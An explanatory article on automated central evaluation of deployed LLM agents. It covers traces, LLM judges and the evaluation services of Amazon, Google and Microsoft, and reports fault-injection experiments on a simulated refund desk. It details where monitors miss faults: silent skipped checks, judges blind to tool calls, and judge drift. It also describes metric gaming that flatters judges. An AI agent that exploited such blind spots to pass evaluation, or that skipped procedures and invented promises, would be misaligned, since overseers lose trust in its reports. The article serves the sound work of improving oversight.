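# Automated central evaluation of deployed LLM agents, and what it can and cannot catch

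## What central evaluation of agents is, and the terms it uses

Central evaluation of AI agents is the practice of scoring many deployed agents with one shared set of automated checks. The agents are programs built on large language models (LLMs), and the checks work on recordings of what the agents did. A team can therefore usually have an agent checked without changing its code, provided the agent already produces the right kind of recordings. The shared service that runs the checks is called a *central evaluation service*. Its scores typically appear on a dashboard, where a manager might see that 94% of last week's runs passed. It is hard to judge how much that number shows about whether the agents did their jobs properly, because that depends on what information was available to the checks and how often they are wrong.

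### Agents and the records they leave

An *agent* is a program in which a language model chooses steps, calls tools and acts on the results to complete a task. A tool is software, such as a database lookup or a payment call, that the model calls by writing its name and inputs. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can change things. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, gives the example of a model that completes a financial transaction on someone's behalf.

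The example throughout is a refund agent. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk to test automated judges. An agent at this desk has seven tools, which fetch the customer's details, look up an order, fetch a policy, check eligibility, issue a refund, escalate a case and send a reply. Its written procedure requires it to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item, check eligibility before issuing a refund, refund exactly the authorised amount, and send a reply that claims only what the earlier steps support. If the order is not eligible, the agent must escalate the case and refund nothing. Some items carry a restocking fee, some return windows have expired, and some orders belong to a different customer.

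The refund tool in this simulation pays out whether or not the agent has checked eligibility. Mohammadi argues that a real payments interface would behave the same way. The procedure therefore exists only as written instructions, so an agent that skips a step gets no error message, and the customer may never notice.

What remains afterwards is the record. A *span* records one step, such as a single call to the refund tool, with its start and end times, its status and whatever details the developers chose to attach. A *trace* gathers the spans of one run or turn: the model calls, the tool calls, their results and the reply. Every span carries the identifier of its trace and, unless it is the first, the identifier of the larger step it belongs to. With these, as OpenTelemetry's *Traces* explains, software can reassemble the whole run even when the steps happened on different machines. A *session*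 holds all the traces of one conversation or task. In AWS's *Understand observability for agentic resources in AgentCore*, the documentation for an agent platform from Amazon's cloud business, a trace covers a single cycle of request and response. A customer who asks for a refund at noon and writes again at one to ask where the money is would leave two traces in one session. (Researchers often write "transcript" or "trajectory" where engineers write "trace".)

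The faults a check can catch depend on whether it reads a span, a trace or a session. A call to the refund tool with a malformed order number is visible in one span. A skipped eligibility check is visible only in the whole trace, since no span records a step that never happened. If the agent tells a customer at noon that the refund will arrive today and an hour later that it will take a week, the contradiction is visible only in the full session.

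A trace also has limits as evidence. The status field on a span shows whether the operation finished without a technical error, so it doesn't reveal that a refund was for the wrong amount. The trace also may not show what happened in the world. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, separates the transcript from the *outcome*, the final state of the environment. In its example, a booking agent ends by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the refund agent, the outcome is whether the money moved. A service that reads only traces has to rely on the payment tool's response, and it has even less evidence if the developers chose not to record message content, which is opt-in under the OpenTelemetry conventions.

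### Why organisations share the checks, and what they check for

A company with one agent can have the team that built it write the tests. This works less well with several hundred agents, because each team measures something slightly different and nobody can compare the results. Google's announcement of evaluation tools for its agent platform describes a single registry for the whole organisation, in which every check has a version and runs unchanged in testing and on live traffic. Google gives a good reason for this: if the scoring stays the same, a drop in live scores points to the agent rather than the measurement. This assumes that the judge also stays the same, which is not guaranteed. A shared registry also saves labour, because a check written by one team can cover every agent that needs it.

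The reason to check live agents is that tests before release, though now common, have limits. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that developers mostly run these tests in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. They add that an AI system may behave differently on the same input at different times. A refund agent that passed 200 prepared cases in March may meet a kind of customer in June that none of those cases covered.

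Sharing criteria across agents has a drawback, though. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP02 Evaluate and track ongoing agent performance* lists applying generic criteria to every agent as a common mistake, because the results then don't reflect what each agent is for. This problem seems inherent in sharing. "Was the reply helpful?" applies to nearly every agent in a company but tests none of them very hard, while "Did the eligibility check come before the refund?" is a more demanding test that is meaningless for an agent that summarises contracts. A central service can hold both kinds of check, but somebody still has to write the specific ones for each agent, which is the work that sharing was supposed to reduce.

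Dashboards tend to group checks under quality, safety and compliance. For the refund agent, *quality* concerns whether it did the job well, such as by paying $72 to a customer who was owed $72 and clearly explaining the restocking fee. *Safety* concerns harm, such as an abusive reply, a stranger's home address in the message, or money paid to someone impersonating the customer. *Compliance* concerns whether the agent followed the rules that bind it, which may be company procedure or the law. Rao and colleagues define compliance monitoring by adherence to "relevant regulations and directives". A run can do well on two of these and fail the third. For example, if the agent refunds the full price of an eligible order without checking eligibility, the customer is satisfied and nobody is harmed, but the agent has broken the procedure, and the next order it refunds this way may not be eligible.

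Products define these terms differently. Google's ready-made Safety metric scores the response against content policies on hate speech, harassment, dangerous content, sexually explicit material and personal information. A polite message confirming a refund to the wrong person could contain none of these. AWS's guidance classes the rate of hallucination (invented facts) as a safety measure, though many people would class it as a quality measure. Readers therefore learn very little from a green "safety" tile until they look up how the product defines safety.

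### Offline evaluation, online evaluation and guardrails

The same rule about eligibility can run at three different moments, and what it can achieve depends on which.

*Offline evaluation* scores an agent on prepared test cases, usually before release. Its main advantage is that the people who write a case can also write a *reference answer*, which is a known correct answer, tool sequence or end state to compare with the run. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) did this in *τ-bench* for simulated retail and airline customers. They wrote each task so that the company's policy allowed only one result. When the conversation ended, a program checked whether the final database matched the correct one and whether the agent's replies included any required information. The agent scored 1 if it passed both checks and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues note that these checks can miss a policy violation.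 For example, an agent could process a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation and still leave the database correct.

*Online evaluation* scores live traffic after the agent has acted. The service usually scores only a sample, as with the Amazon product in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026), and runs outside the sample get no score. Google gives cost as the reason for sampling. Live traffic has no reference answers, because nobody worked out in advance what each customer should receive. Anthropic lists this lack of ground truth among the weaknesses of production monitoring, along with problems reaching users before the team hears of them. A low score for a refund agent appears after the agent has paid, so online evaluation can't prevent that mistake. It can help prevent later ones if someone in the organisation reads the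 score, finds the cause and fixes the agent.

A *guardrail* is a check in the request path that can block an action before it happens. According to Constellation Research's *AWS adds AI agent policy, evaluation tools to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, Amazon sells a policy control that intercepts every call before execution, separate from its evaluation tool. For the refund agent, a guardrail could refuse any refund call that doesn't follow a successful eligibility check. Of the three arrangements, only this one stops the bad payment on a live case. It also has the least room for error, because the customer waits while the check runs and a false alarm denies money to someone who was owed it. A false alarm in online evaluation takes a reviewer a few minutes to resolve.

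### Code-based checks and LLM judges

An *evaluator* is one automated check that turns a span, trace or session into a score or a pass/fail verdict. Some evaluators are *code-based checks*, which are program rules that use no language model. They can confirm that the refunded amount equals the authorised amount, or that the eligibility check came before the payment. Such a check takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it can fail a valid run that doesn't match the pattern the programmer had in mind. For this reason, Anthropic advises against insisting on a fixed order of tool calls, and says it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took. This advice is sensible for judging quality but suits compliance poorly, because a procedure can require steps to happen in a particular order. An agent that checks eligibility after paying has not followed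 the refund procedure.

Other evaluators are *LLM judges*. The service sends a language model some or all of the trace and a *rubric*, the written criteria for the verdict. The model returns a verdict, often with its reasons. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this method. It found that GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. The judge compared two answers, scored one answer alone, or scored it with a reference solution provided. The paper also reported that judges could favour an answer because of its position or length.

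A judge is useful to a central service because it can handle free text. If the refund agent promises a discount that isn't in the policy, a judge might catch it, but a rule that compares amounts can't. According to Anthropic, however, judges cost more than code, can give different verdicts on the same material, and need calibration against human graders.

The information a judge receives matters at least as much as how capable the judge is. Some setups pass it only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. In the earlier example, the agent issued a full-price refund without checking eligibility. Its reply was word for word what a proper run would have produced, so a judge that reads only the request and the reply can't tell the two runs apart, however capable it is. The skipped check is a *silent fault*, a fault in how the agent worked that leaves the final outcome correct. A judge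 that receives every step has evidence of the fault, though it may still miss it.

### Measuring an evaluator

A table of counts is the standard way to track the two kinds of mistake evaluators make. In the invented example below, the refund agent handles 1,000 cases, an evaluator scores every run, and a careful human audit finds that 100 of the runs contain a fault.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
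|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound runs | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The *fault rate* is the true share of runs that contain a fault, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. *Recall* is the share of faulty runs that the evaluator flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound runs that it flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged runs that are faulty, 80 out of 125, or 64%. Precision determines how often a reviewer who opens a flagged run finds a fault, and it falls as faults become rarer, even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

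The dashboard shows only the bottom row, so its reader sees 125 flags in 1,000 runs, a pass rate of 87.5%, but cannot tell that 20 faulty runs passed or that 45 of the flags are mistaken. An evaluator that flagged one run in eight at random would, on average, produce the same pass rate. To fill in the upper rows, someone has to find out which runs were faulty, whether by having people label them, by planting faults, or by waiting to see how each case turned out.

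Recall alone can also make an evaluator look better than it is, since one that flags every run has a recall of 100%. To address this, Mohammadi plants a fault in a sound run and shows the evaluator both versions. *Paired discrimination* is the flag rate on the faulty runs minus the flag rate on the same runs without the fault, so an evaluator that flags every run scores zero. If an evaluator flags 80 of 100 faulty versions and 30 of the 100 originals, its paired discrimination is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50.

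A score can also change when the agent's work stays the same. *Judge drift* is a change in scores caused by a change in the judge. For example, if the judge's supplier updates the underlying model and the new version is stricter about tone, the refund agent's pass rate may fall overnight. *Metric gaming* means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure, whether on purpose or through optimisation. A team might notice that the judge gives higher scores to replies that apologise, and instruct the agent to open every reply with an apology. The pass rate rises, but the agent still skips the eligibility check as often as before.

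## How the services are built, from their own documentation

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each sell central evaluation as part of their platforms for building and running agents. Amazon's documentation gives the most detail about what happens to a recorded session. Amazon released its service, AgentCore Evaluations, as a preview in four regions (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025) and made it generally available on 31 March 2026.

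Suppose a customer returns $80 headphones that carry an $8 restocking fee. The refund agent pays back $72 and sends a reply. This section explains how that refund leads to a number on a dashboard.

### From the refund to the dashboard

The agent's software first has to record what the agent did. To do this, developers usually install an *instrumentation library*, a package that hooks into the agent's framework and emits a span whenever the agent calls a model or a tool. Each span carries a *scope name*, which identifies the library. According to AWS's *Supported agent frameworks*, the service uses this name to determine whether it can process the span and which fields to look in. The spans go to CloudWatch, Amazon's store for logs and monitoring data, where the evaluation service reads them.

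The service then sorts the spans by kind. AWS's *Telemetry setup and delivery* lists three kinds: the top-level run of the agent, a single call to the model, and a single call to a tool. The service takes the customer's request, the agent's reply, and each tool's inputs and outputs from these spans. HKU SPACE's *Evaluate any agent framework with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations*, a repost of an article by Amazon staff, adds that the service ignores all other spans, including those for document retrieval, memory and guardrail checks. If a guardrail blocked a first attempt to pay the full $80, a judge would have evidence of the block only if the refusal also appeared in a tool result or in the model's messages.

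Next, the service groups the spans by session identifier and rebuilds the conversation. AWS's *Evaluate agent performance with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations* describes a conversion to one unified format, which is why the same evaluator can score agents built with different frameworks. AWS's *Create online evaluation* defines a session as complete after a set idle time, 15 minutes by default and 60 at most. For the customer who gets contradictory answers an hour apart, the default would mark the session complete long before the second message, so a session-level judge could score it without the contradiction.

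By default, the service scores a 10% sample of finished sessions, and a team can add up to five filters to choose which sessions are eligible. In the earlier example of 1,000 refund cases with 100 faulty runs, a 10% sample would contain about ten faulty runs, and an evaluator with 80% recall would flag about eight of them. The sampling rate is easy to set incorrectly because in Amazon's Python toolkit 1.0 means 1% of interactions, not all of them. Scoring every session can require a lot of processing. The service handles up to a million tokens (fragments of words) a minute per account in large regions. If ten evaluators each process every session, and each session is 10,000 tokens long, the service reaches that limit at about ten sessions a minute.

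Up to ten evaluators run on each chosen session. Each works at one of three levels, and AWS's *Create evaluator* specifies what a custom judge can receive at each:

| Level | What the judge scores | What else it can receive | A refund fault within view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | One tool call | Earlier turns, the current request, the calls made before this one, the list of tools | A refund call with no eligibility check before it |
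| Trace | The reply in one turn | Earlier turns, the current request and tool calls | A reply that promises $80 when the agent paid $72 |
| Session | The whole conversation | Every request, reply and tool call, and the list of tools | Two replies that contradict each other |

A tool-level judge therefore gets more than the span it scores, and could detect a skipped eligibility check if its prompt includes a question about one. But the standard inputs don't include the agent's written procedure at any level. A custom judge can apply the refund rules only if they are in its own prompt or in the conversation, as when the refund agent fetches the policy with a tool.

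What a judge catches depends heavily on its prompt. AWS gives a complete sample prompt for a trace-level judge, which includes the question "Is this a good and accurate response to the task?" and an instruction that style and presentation "do not matter". The top rating is for a response that is "completely accurate and directly answers the question". If the refund agent skipped the eligibility check and replied that $72 was on its way, the judge would have the evidence, because it receives the turn's tool calls. But the reply would be accurate, and the prompt's criterion is accuracy, so a judge that followed its instructions closely would give the top rating. The sample includes one rule specific to its agent, a penalty for answering anything outside weather and mathematics. A refund team would have to add its own procedure to the prompt in the same way.

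The service appends a standard instruction that makes the judge write its reason before its score. In *I tried the batch evaluation (Preview) of AgentCore Evaluations*, Jinno (2026) describes building a demonstration IT helpdesk agent and having the service score 13 sessions. Each result included a number, a label and an explanation. For one reply about a support ticket, the judge for faithfulness (whether the reply matches the tool output) listed six fields from the ticket and ticked each one off against the reply. A reviewer can therefore check the judge's reasoning as well as its verdict.

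Finally, the scores go back to CloudWatch. AWS's *Agent details* describes a trend graph for each evaluator, with alarms that a team can set on particular values. AWS's *Diagnostic skill source*, a troubleshooting guide, says to allow the idle time plus about five minutes for processing, so with default settings the score for the headphones conversation appears roughly twenty minutes after the customer's last message. An alarm on an average is also insensitive to a single bad run, because one refund to an impostor, if the judge catches it, lowers the pass rate of 100 sampled sessions by only one percentage point.

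### When "no code changes" is true

According to the Amazon article that HKU SPACE reposted, the service determines how to read an agent's spans "with no changes to your agent code". This is fair for the agent's logic, since nobody has to rewrite the refund procedure to have it scored, but the claim depends on quite a few things already being in place.

The customer has to switch on tracing for the agent and a search feature for the CloudWatch account. The service must recognise the instrumentation library, and AWS supports only the Python versions. A company that wrote its own tracing under its own scope name gets no evaluations, even if its spans follow the published conventions exactly. The spans must carry the session identifier, which Amazon's own hosting adds automatically. The service must also be able to read the message content. By default, agents created before 20 July 2026 send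 their spans and message text to different places, and if the team points the service only at the spans, the judges of response quality return errors.

Some of the remaining conditions do involve the agent's code. An agent built with LlamaIndex, a framework for working with documents, must use particular agent types, because others emit no top-level span for the turn. Agents on Amazon's hosting should send, or flush, any buffered spans before returning a reply, because the platform suspends the program immediately afterwards and they may not get sent. According to the article, telemetry missing because of an omitted flush is the most common source of evaluation failures. The article's examples add a function of a few lines to each agent to flush the spans.

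Google can grade an agent's existing sessions if the agent is deployed on Google's platform with telemetry enabled. Microsoft's Foundry automatically collects traces from four frameworks, and agents built on anything else need their own instrumentation, according to skohlmeier's *Generally Available* (2026), an announcement on Microsoft's blog.

When a condition for evaluation isn't met, Amazon's service usually returns an error or no result. For example, it ignores spans with an unrecognised scope name, so if all of an agent's spans have one, the evaluation comes back empty. A pass rate of 94% on a dashboard therefore covers only the agents and sessions that the service could read, and the missing ones may well be the unusual agents that most need checking.

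Counting missing evidence as success is worse. An earlier page of Microsoft's documentation describes a tool-call evaluator that outputs a "pass" when the agent used a tool the evaluator couldn't assess, and notes the reason. An analyst can use the note to filter these cases out, but a manager who sees only the total would count them as good runs. Microsoft's *Agent evaluators* now advises customers to avoid several evaluators when a conversation includes tools such as web search, SharePoint or the code interpreter.

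AWS's documentation is inconsistent about which agents qualify. *Understanding input spans* lists three recognised scope names, while AWS's list of supported frameworks has nine, covering six frameworks. The troubleshooting guide still describes the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, as unsupported, although the SDK is now on the longer list. Running one session and checking for a score is probably a better test than reading the documentation.

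### What Amazon supplies, and who controls the judge

The general release of AgentCore Evaluations included 13 built-in evaluators, all LLM judges. One scores whole sessions on whether the agent met the user's goals. Some score single replies for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and faithfulness, and others score single tool calls for the choice of tool and its inputs. The two safety judges check for harmful content and stereotyping.

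Amazon has since added more evaluators. Three compare the agent's tool calls with an expected sequence. Two others, described in AWS's *Skill evaluators*, concern *skills*, which are instruction files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. One of these two is unusually relevant to compliance because it gives the judge the full text of the skill and the whole session. The judge decides whether the agent carried out each prescribed step fully, partly or not at all. If the refund procedure were in a skill file, this evaluator would have both the rule and the evidence, which a general helpfulness judge lacks. However, it runs only when the trace includes the file's text, and its scale may be too lenient. An agent that did everything except check eligibility might score 0.75 ("Mostly Followed"), even though that check protects the company's money.

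Customers can't change the models or prompts of the built-in judges, according to AWS's *Built-in evaluators*. AWS's *Evaluators* says this restriction is meant "to preserve consistency and reliability", but it also says Amazon "will continue improving their quality", and those changes could make the judges less consistent over time. AWS's *Third-party evaluators*, which covers ready-made evaluators from the open-source libraries DeepEval and AutoEval, says explicitly that customers can't select a version and that the service manages upgrades. These evaluators run on the same model as the built-in ones, so if Amazon replaced that model, it could cause judge drift across the whole dashboard at once.

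In Microsoft's announcement, skohlmeier argues that agents need continuous evaluation because updates to the underlying models can shift their style and reasoning in ways that a team's tests don't always reveal. The same argument applies to LLM judges, which run on the same kind of model. Telling whether the judge or the agent has changed takes statistical work beyond reading the graph.

A team that wants a steadier measure can write a custom evaluator and specify a dated version of the judge model. Amazon publishes the prompts of its built-in judges, so the team can start from a copy. It also locks custom evaluators against editing while a live evaluation uses them. A quicker option is to keep Amazon's prompt and scoring but run them on a model the team chooses. This holds only the model constant, and Amazon doesn't validate the chosen model against each metric. Either way, the team takes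 on some of the upkeep it hoped to avoid by buying a shared service.

### Rubrics that Google generates, and Microsoft's fixed questions

Google's Agent Platform handles specific criteria differently. Alongside more than 20 ready-made metrics, it offers what Google calls an *adaptive rubric*, a set of pass/fail tests that a language model writes for each test case. The model bases the tests on the definition of the test case, the developer's instructions to the agent and the declarations of the tools the agent can call. A judge then grades the trace against each test and gives a verdict and a reason. In the headphones example, the model might write tests such as "the agent checked eligibility before issuing the refund" and "the reply mentions the restocking fee".

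Generating rubrics automatically could remove much of the labour of writing checks for every agent. It also brings the agent's own instructions into the evaluation, which a generic question about helpfulness doesn't. But if the developer forgot to mention a right that consumer law gives the customer, nothing in the instructions would prompt the generator to test for it, so the rubric is likely to omit it too. The generator can also omit a rule that is in the instructions. And since the tests differ from case to case, two agents that both pass 90% of their tests may have faced tests of very different difficulty. Google lets developers steer the generation with written guidelines, review the resulting rubrics and reuse them across agents. That review seems essential for a compliance check.

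*Online monitors* apply the metrics in Google's shared registry to live traffic. They support sampling, filters and dashboards, and send alerts by email or chat when scores drift. Google's ready-made Task Success metric grades whether the agent fulfilled the goal, based on "observable outcomes and confirmations in the agent's responses". An agent's statement that it has paid a refund counts as such a confirmation, even if the payment failed.

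Microsoft Foundry splits evaluation into narrower measures. *Intent resolution* scores how well the agent identified what the user wanted from 1 to 5, and a threshold turns the score into a pass or a fail. *Tool-call accuracy* uses the same kind of scale to rate whether the agent made the right calls with the right parameters. *Task adherence* checks whether the agent's actions followed its rules, procedures and policy constraints, and it is the closest match to the refund procedure. Customers choose which deployed model acts as judge, which gives them more control over the judge than they have with Amazon's built-in evaluators.

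The task adherence judge works from the system message (the standing instructions given to the agent) and the steps the agent took, but Microsoft makes the system message optional and accepts plain text for the request and response. A developer who passes in only the customer's message and the final reply will still get a verdict, even though the judge saw neither the refund rules nor the tool calls. On a dashboard, that verdict would look the same as one based on the full record. Microsoft recommends this evaluator for "validating compliance in regulated environments", but unlike tool-call accuracy, it was still labeled a preview, and the same documentation advises against using previews in production.

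Datadog, which sells monitoring for software wherever it runs, lists template evaluations for goal completeness, hallucination, tool selection and the correctness of tool arguments, much like the platforms' own. It adds evaluations for sentiment and prompt injection (text that tries to make the agent disobey its instructions). A sentiment evaluation is easy to apply to every agent because it needs no knowledge of the agent's task. It can mislead for the same reason, since a customer who receives a refund that the policy forbids is likely to sound delighted.

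### Why expected sequences stay offline

The most direct way to check procedure in a prepared test case is to list the tool calls that a correct run should make. AWS's *Dataset evaluations* describes a runner that runs an agent on such cases and gives the evaluators the expected sequence of calls, along with expected replies and other assertions. In the headphones example, the sequence would follow the agent's written procedure and end with the refund and the reply.

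Amazon offers three degrees of strictness, which Jinno illustrates. An exact match allows no extra calls, an in-order match allows other calls between the expected ones, and an any-order match requires only that every expected call occurs. The in-order match suits the refund agent best, because an exact match would fail a sound run in which the agent looked up the order twice, and an any-order match would pass a run in which it paid the refund before checking eligibility. Microsoft's equivalent has the same three modes and can also compare parameters, so it could catch an agent that made the right calls in the right order but refunded $80.

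None of Amazon's three is available for live traffic. According to AWS, the service also detects any custom judge that refers to a reference answer and blocks it from online use. Such checks would be hard to run on live traffic because the right sequence depends on the order. It ends in a refund if the order is eligible and in an escalation if it isn't. To know which ending is right for a new customer, the service would have to work out whether the order is eligible, which is a large part of the agent's own job.

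Some rules, however, hold in every case and don't need a reference answer. "No refund without an earlier eligibility check" applies whatever the customer ordered. A team can write this rule as a code-based check and run it on live traffic. On Amazon's service, such a check is a small program that receives the session's spans. The program could also compare the amount the eligibility tool authorised with the amount the agent paid. So the restriction limits compliance checking less than it first appears to, provided somebody in the organisation writes such rules for each agent.

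### One question, many policies

When nobody writes such rules, the dashboard relies on the same evaluators for every agent. A company might run two refund agents, one for a brand that accepts returns at any time and one for a brand that stops accepting them after 30 days. If both agents refund a customer on day 45, the first is right and the second is wrong, but their transcripts could be almost identical. A judge without the policies has no basis for scoring them differently.

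This problem is especially clear with tool-selection judges. In *Agent Tool Selection*, a template from Arize, another maker of AI monitoring software, the judge uses the list of available tools to decide whether the selected tool is "the best choice to answer the question". For a customer who writes "I want my money back", the refund tool is the best choice, but whether the agent was allowed to use it depends on the order and the policy.

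Jinno's helpdesk unintentionally gives a real example. One of the sample requests asked for a password reset and gave only an employee number. The agent had a tool for resetting passwords but none for verifying who was asking, and its instructions didn't mention identity. All 13 sessions got a perfect score for meeting the user's goals. In many companies, resetting a password for anyone who types in a staff number would be a serious security failure. The scores weren't necessarily wrong, because the agent broke none of its instructions and a real deployment might have verified the employee at login. But the judge had no information about what the company would consider acceptable. Perfect scores from such a small demonstration show that the pipeline runs, but they are very little evidence of whether it would catch a fault.

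The helpfulness judge in the same test gave one session its top label, "Above And Beyond", partly because the agent offered three troubleshooting steps that nobody had asked for. This standard is reasonable for a helpdesk, but it could reward a refund agent that must claim only what its earlier steps support for the improvisation that the policy is meant to prevent.

### The missing error rates

Documentation is good evidence of how a service is designed, such as which fields a judge receives, who can change its prompt, and what happens to sessions outside the sample. It is much weaker evidence that the judges are right. AWS describes its built-in evaluators as "tested and benchmarked for performance" but gives no results, and it makes no claims about the quality of the evaluators from DeepEval and AutoEval. Google describes its metrics as calibrated but gives no figures. Microsoft's evaluator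 reference shows precision and recall in one sample output, but these compare an agent's steps with the expected steps and do not measure how often the evaluator is wrong. Alongside these descriptions, none of the three companies publishes a recall or false-alarm rate for any of its judges.

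## Experiments that plant known faults in agent runs

Researchers can measure how often an evaluator misses faults by planting them. They take a run they know is correct, change one thing in it, and have the evaluator score both versions. An evaluator that flags the altered run and passes the original has probably detected the change. If it flags both, it is reacting to something else.

Software engineers have tested their test suites for about half a century by inserting small bugs into a program and checking whether the tests fail. The same method is called *fault injection* when applied to agent runs. It needs no human graders, because whoever planted the fault knows what is wrong and at which step. Its weakness is that the faults are artificial.

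### The refund desk as a test bench

Mohammadi built the simulated refund desk for this kind of experiment. A fixed script with no language model produced the correct runs, and an automated test confirmed that each one followed the rules and reached the right outcome. To create a faulty run, a second program edited the script's list of tool calls at one step and ran the edited list from the beginning, so the simulated desk actually returned every tool result in the run. The final set had 100 clean runs and 50 for each of six faults, for a total of 400.

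| Fault | The single edit | Is the outcome still correct? | Does the reply change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of fetching the policy | Yes | No |
| Invented argument | Fetches the policy for a made-up product code | Yes | No |
| Skipped check | Refunds the order total without checking eligibility | Only if there is no restocking fee | No |
| Wrong amount | Refunds the order total when the check authorised less | No | No |
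| Early stop | Stops before refunding or escalating, and sends a holding message | No | Yes |
| Invented promise | Adds a false sentence to the reply | Yes | Yes |

Five evaluators scored all 400 runs. One was a code-based check with eight rules. The other four were LLM judges, which ran on a single workstation:

- The *reply-only judge* received the request and the agent's final reply. It used Qwen2.5 14B, a freely downloadable model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size).
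- The *step judge* used the same model, but received every step of the run and an instruction to check each one.
- The *8B judge* had the step judge's prompt and a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.
- The *voting judge* took the majority verdict of three samples from the 14B step judge.

All four had the refund procedure in their prompts.

### High recall with no detection

The reply-only judge flagged 61% of the faulty runs. Its recall was 34% each for the wrong tool and the invented argument, 74% for the skipped check, and 76% for the wrong amount. But none of these four faults changes the reply, so the judge could not have detected them.

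Paired discrimination exposes this. For *n* pairs of runs, the formula is:

paired discrimination = (*F* − *C*) / *n*

Here *F* is the number of pairs in which the evaluator flags only the faulty run, and *C* is the number in which it flags only the clean one. For the invented promise, the reply-only judge flagged 25 of the 50 faulty runs, a recall of 50%, but it also flagged 17 of the 50 clean runs. *F* was 10 and *C* was 2, so its paired discrimination was (10 − 2) / 50 = 0.16. For the four faults that leave the reply unchanged, *F* and *C* were both zero.

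The recall figures for those four faults differed because the judge flagged some situations more often than others, even when the agent had made no mistake. Among clean runs, it flagged 13 of 17 full-price refunds and 10 of 17 refunds with a restocking fee, but none of the 50 cases in which the agent correctly escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer order. Skipped checks and wrong amounts can occur only where a refund is due, and the judge tended to flag those runs anyway. Someone who saw only the recall figures would have wrongly concluded that it was fairly good at spotting wrong amounts.

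Silent faults don't by themselves explain this, because a silent fault is not necessarily absent from the reply. Suppose the agent pays $80 for the headphones when the check authorised $72. The outcome is wrong, so the fault isn't silent, but in Mohammadi's set the amount in the reply is still $72. When the agent invents a promise but issues the correct refund, the fault is silent, yet any judge can read the false sentence in the reply.

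Separating the two affects how people interpret recall. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that broke the outcome and 45% of the silent ones, so it appears to catch the serious failures. Measured against the clean originals, the figures fall to 0.39 and 0.05, and all of what remains comes from the two faults that change the reply. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting paired discrimination separately for faults that reach the judge's input and faults that don't, as well as by outcome.

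The faulty runs unrealistically kept the script's original reply even when the agent had paid the wrong amount, whereas a real model at the same desk stated the amount it had paid in all 20 of its refund replies. A live reply-only judge might therefore have a little more evidence, though it could recognize "$80" as wrong only if it had been told about the restocking fee.

### The same model with every step in view

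The step judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs, a paired discrimination of 1.00 on all four fault types. With only 100 clean runs, however, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%, and a rate that high would matter a lot when faults are rare.

The step judge also caught 48 of the 50 early stops, but only 9 of the 50 invented promises. Mohammadi used four false sentences for these promises. The judge caught the one about a voucher all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in a combined 42 runs. In one miss, the reply ended "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no tool result mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps and concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, with a reported confidence of 0.92.

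The judge had the information it needed to catch this, because the sentence was in its input and the procedure in its prompt requires that earlier steps support every claim in a reply. In at least 11 of the 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented content in its explanation and accepted it. A separate faithfulness check, like Amazon's, may well do better, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

The step judge differed from the reply-only judge in both its evidence and its instructions, so Mohammadi ran an experiment in October 2026 to separate their effects. A judge that saw only the reply but was told to check each step still couldn't detect the faults that left the reply unchanged. A judge that saw every step but was told to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to scored 0.69 on those faults. It caught every skipped check and wrong amount, 32 of the 50 invented arguments, and only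 6 of the 50 wrong tools.

This result is mildly encouraging for services whose judge prompts ask only about the quality of the reply, because a judge with the full record may still flag a skipped eligibility check. But Mohammadi's prompt included the refund procedure, and the result may not hold for a judge whose prompt leaves it out.

The step judge was also better at detecting faults than at identifying their type. It gave the wrong type to 74 of the 257 faults it detected. For example, it labelled 35 of the 50 invented arguments as wrong tools. Engineers using a dashboard that sorted flags by these labels would look at how the agent chooses tools when the actual problem was made-up product codes.

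### A smaller judge, three votes and a software update

The 8B judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Its recall was 99%, so a team that measured only recall would have preferred it to the 14B step judge, but its paired discrimination was about zero. Its output wasn't obviously bad, because it named the right step for 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged. The clearest warning sign was that it gave only 15 distinct explanations across 400 verdicts. Mohammadi tried just one prompt, so it isn't clear how much of this failure is due to the model.

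Taking a majority vote over three samples from the judge didn't help. Recall went from 86% to 84%, and judging took 30.2 seconds per run instead of 10.4. A vote can correct a judge's mistakes only if they vary from sample to sample, and here they mostly didn't. Of the 42 invented promises that the voting judge missed, 32 weren't flagged in any of the three samples.

The October experiment also showed that updating the *inference engine*, the software that runs the model, can cause judge drift. Mohammadi used the same model files and prompts as in August but a newer version of the engine. The reply-only judge gave the same verdict as in August on only 289 of the 400 runs. Its recall on the four faults absent from the reply fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. The largest drop for a single fault type was 54 percentage points. The judge's paired discrimination was zero both times.

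Even when a team specifies a dated version of its judge model, other things can still change the score. The step judge was much steadier, repeating its verdict on 392 of the 400 runs, and the 8 changes all involved early stops and invented promises. So in this experiment, the verdicts that the judge could base on clear evidence hardly changed.

### Eight rules and their two blind spots

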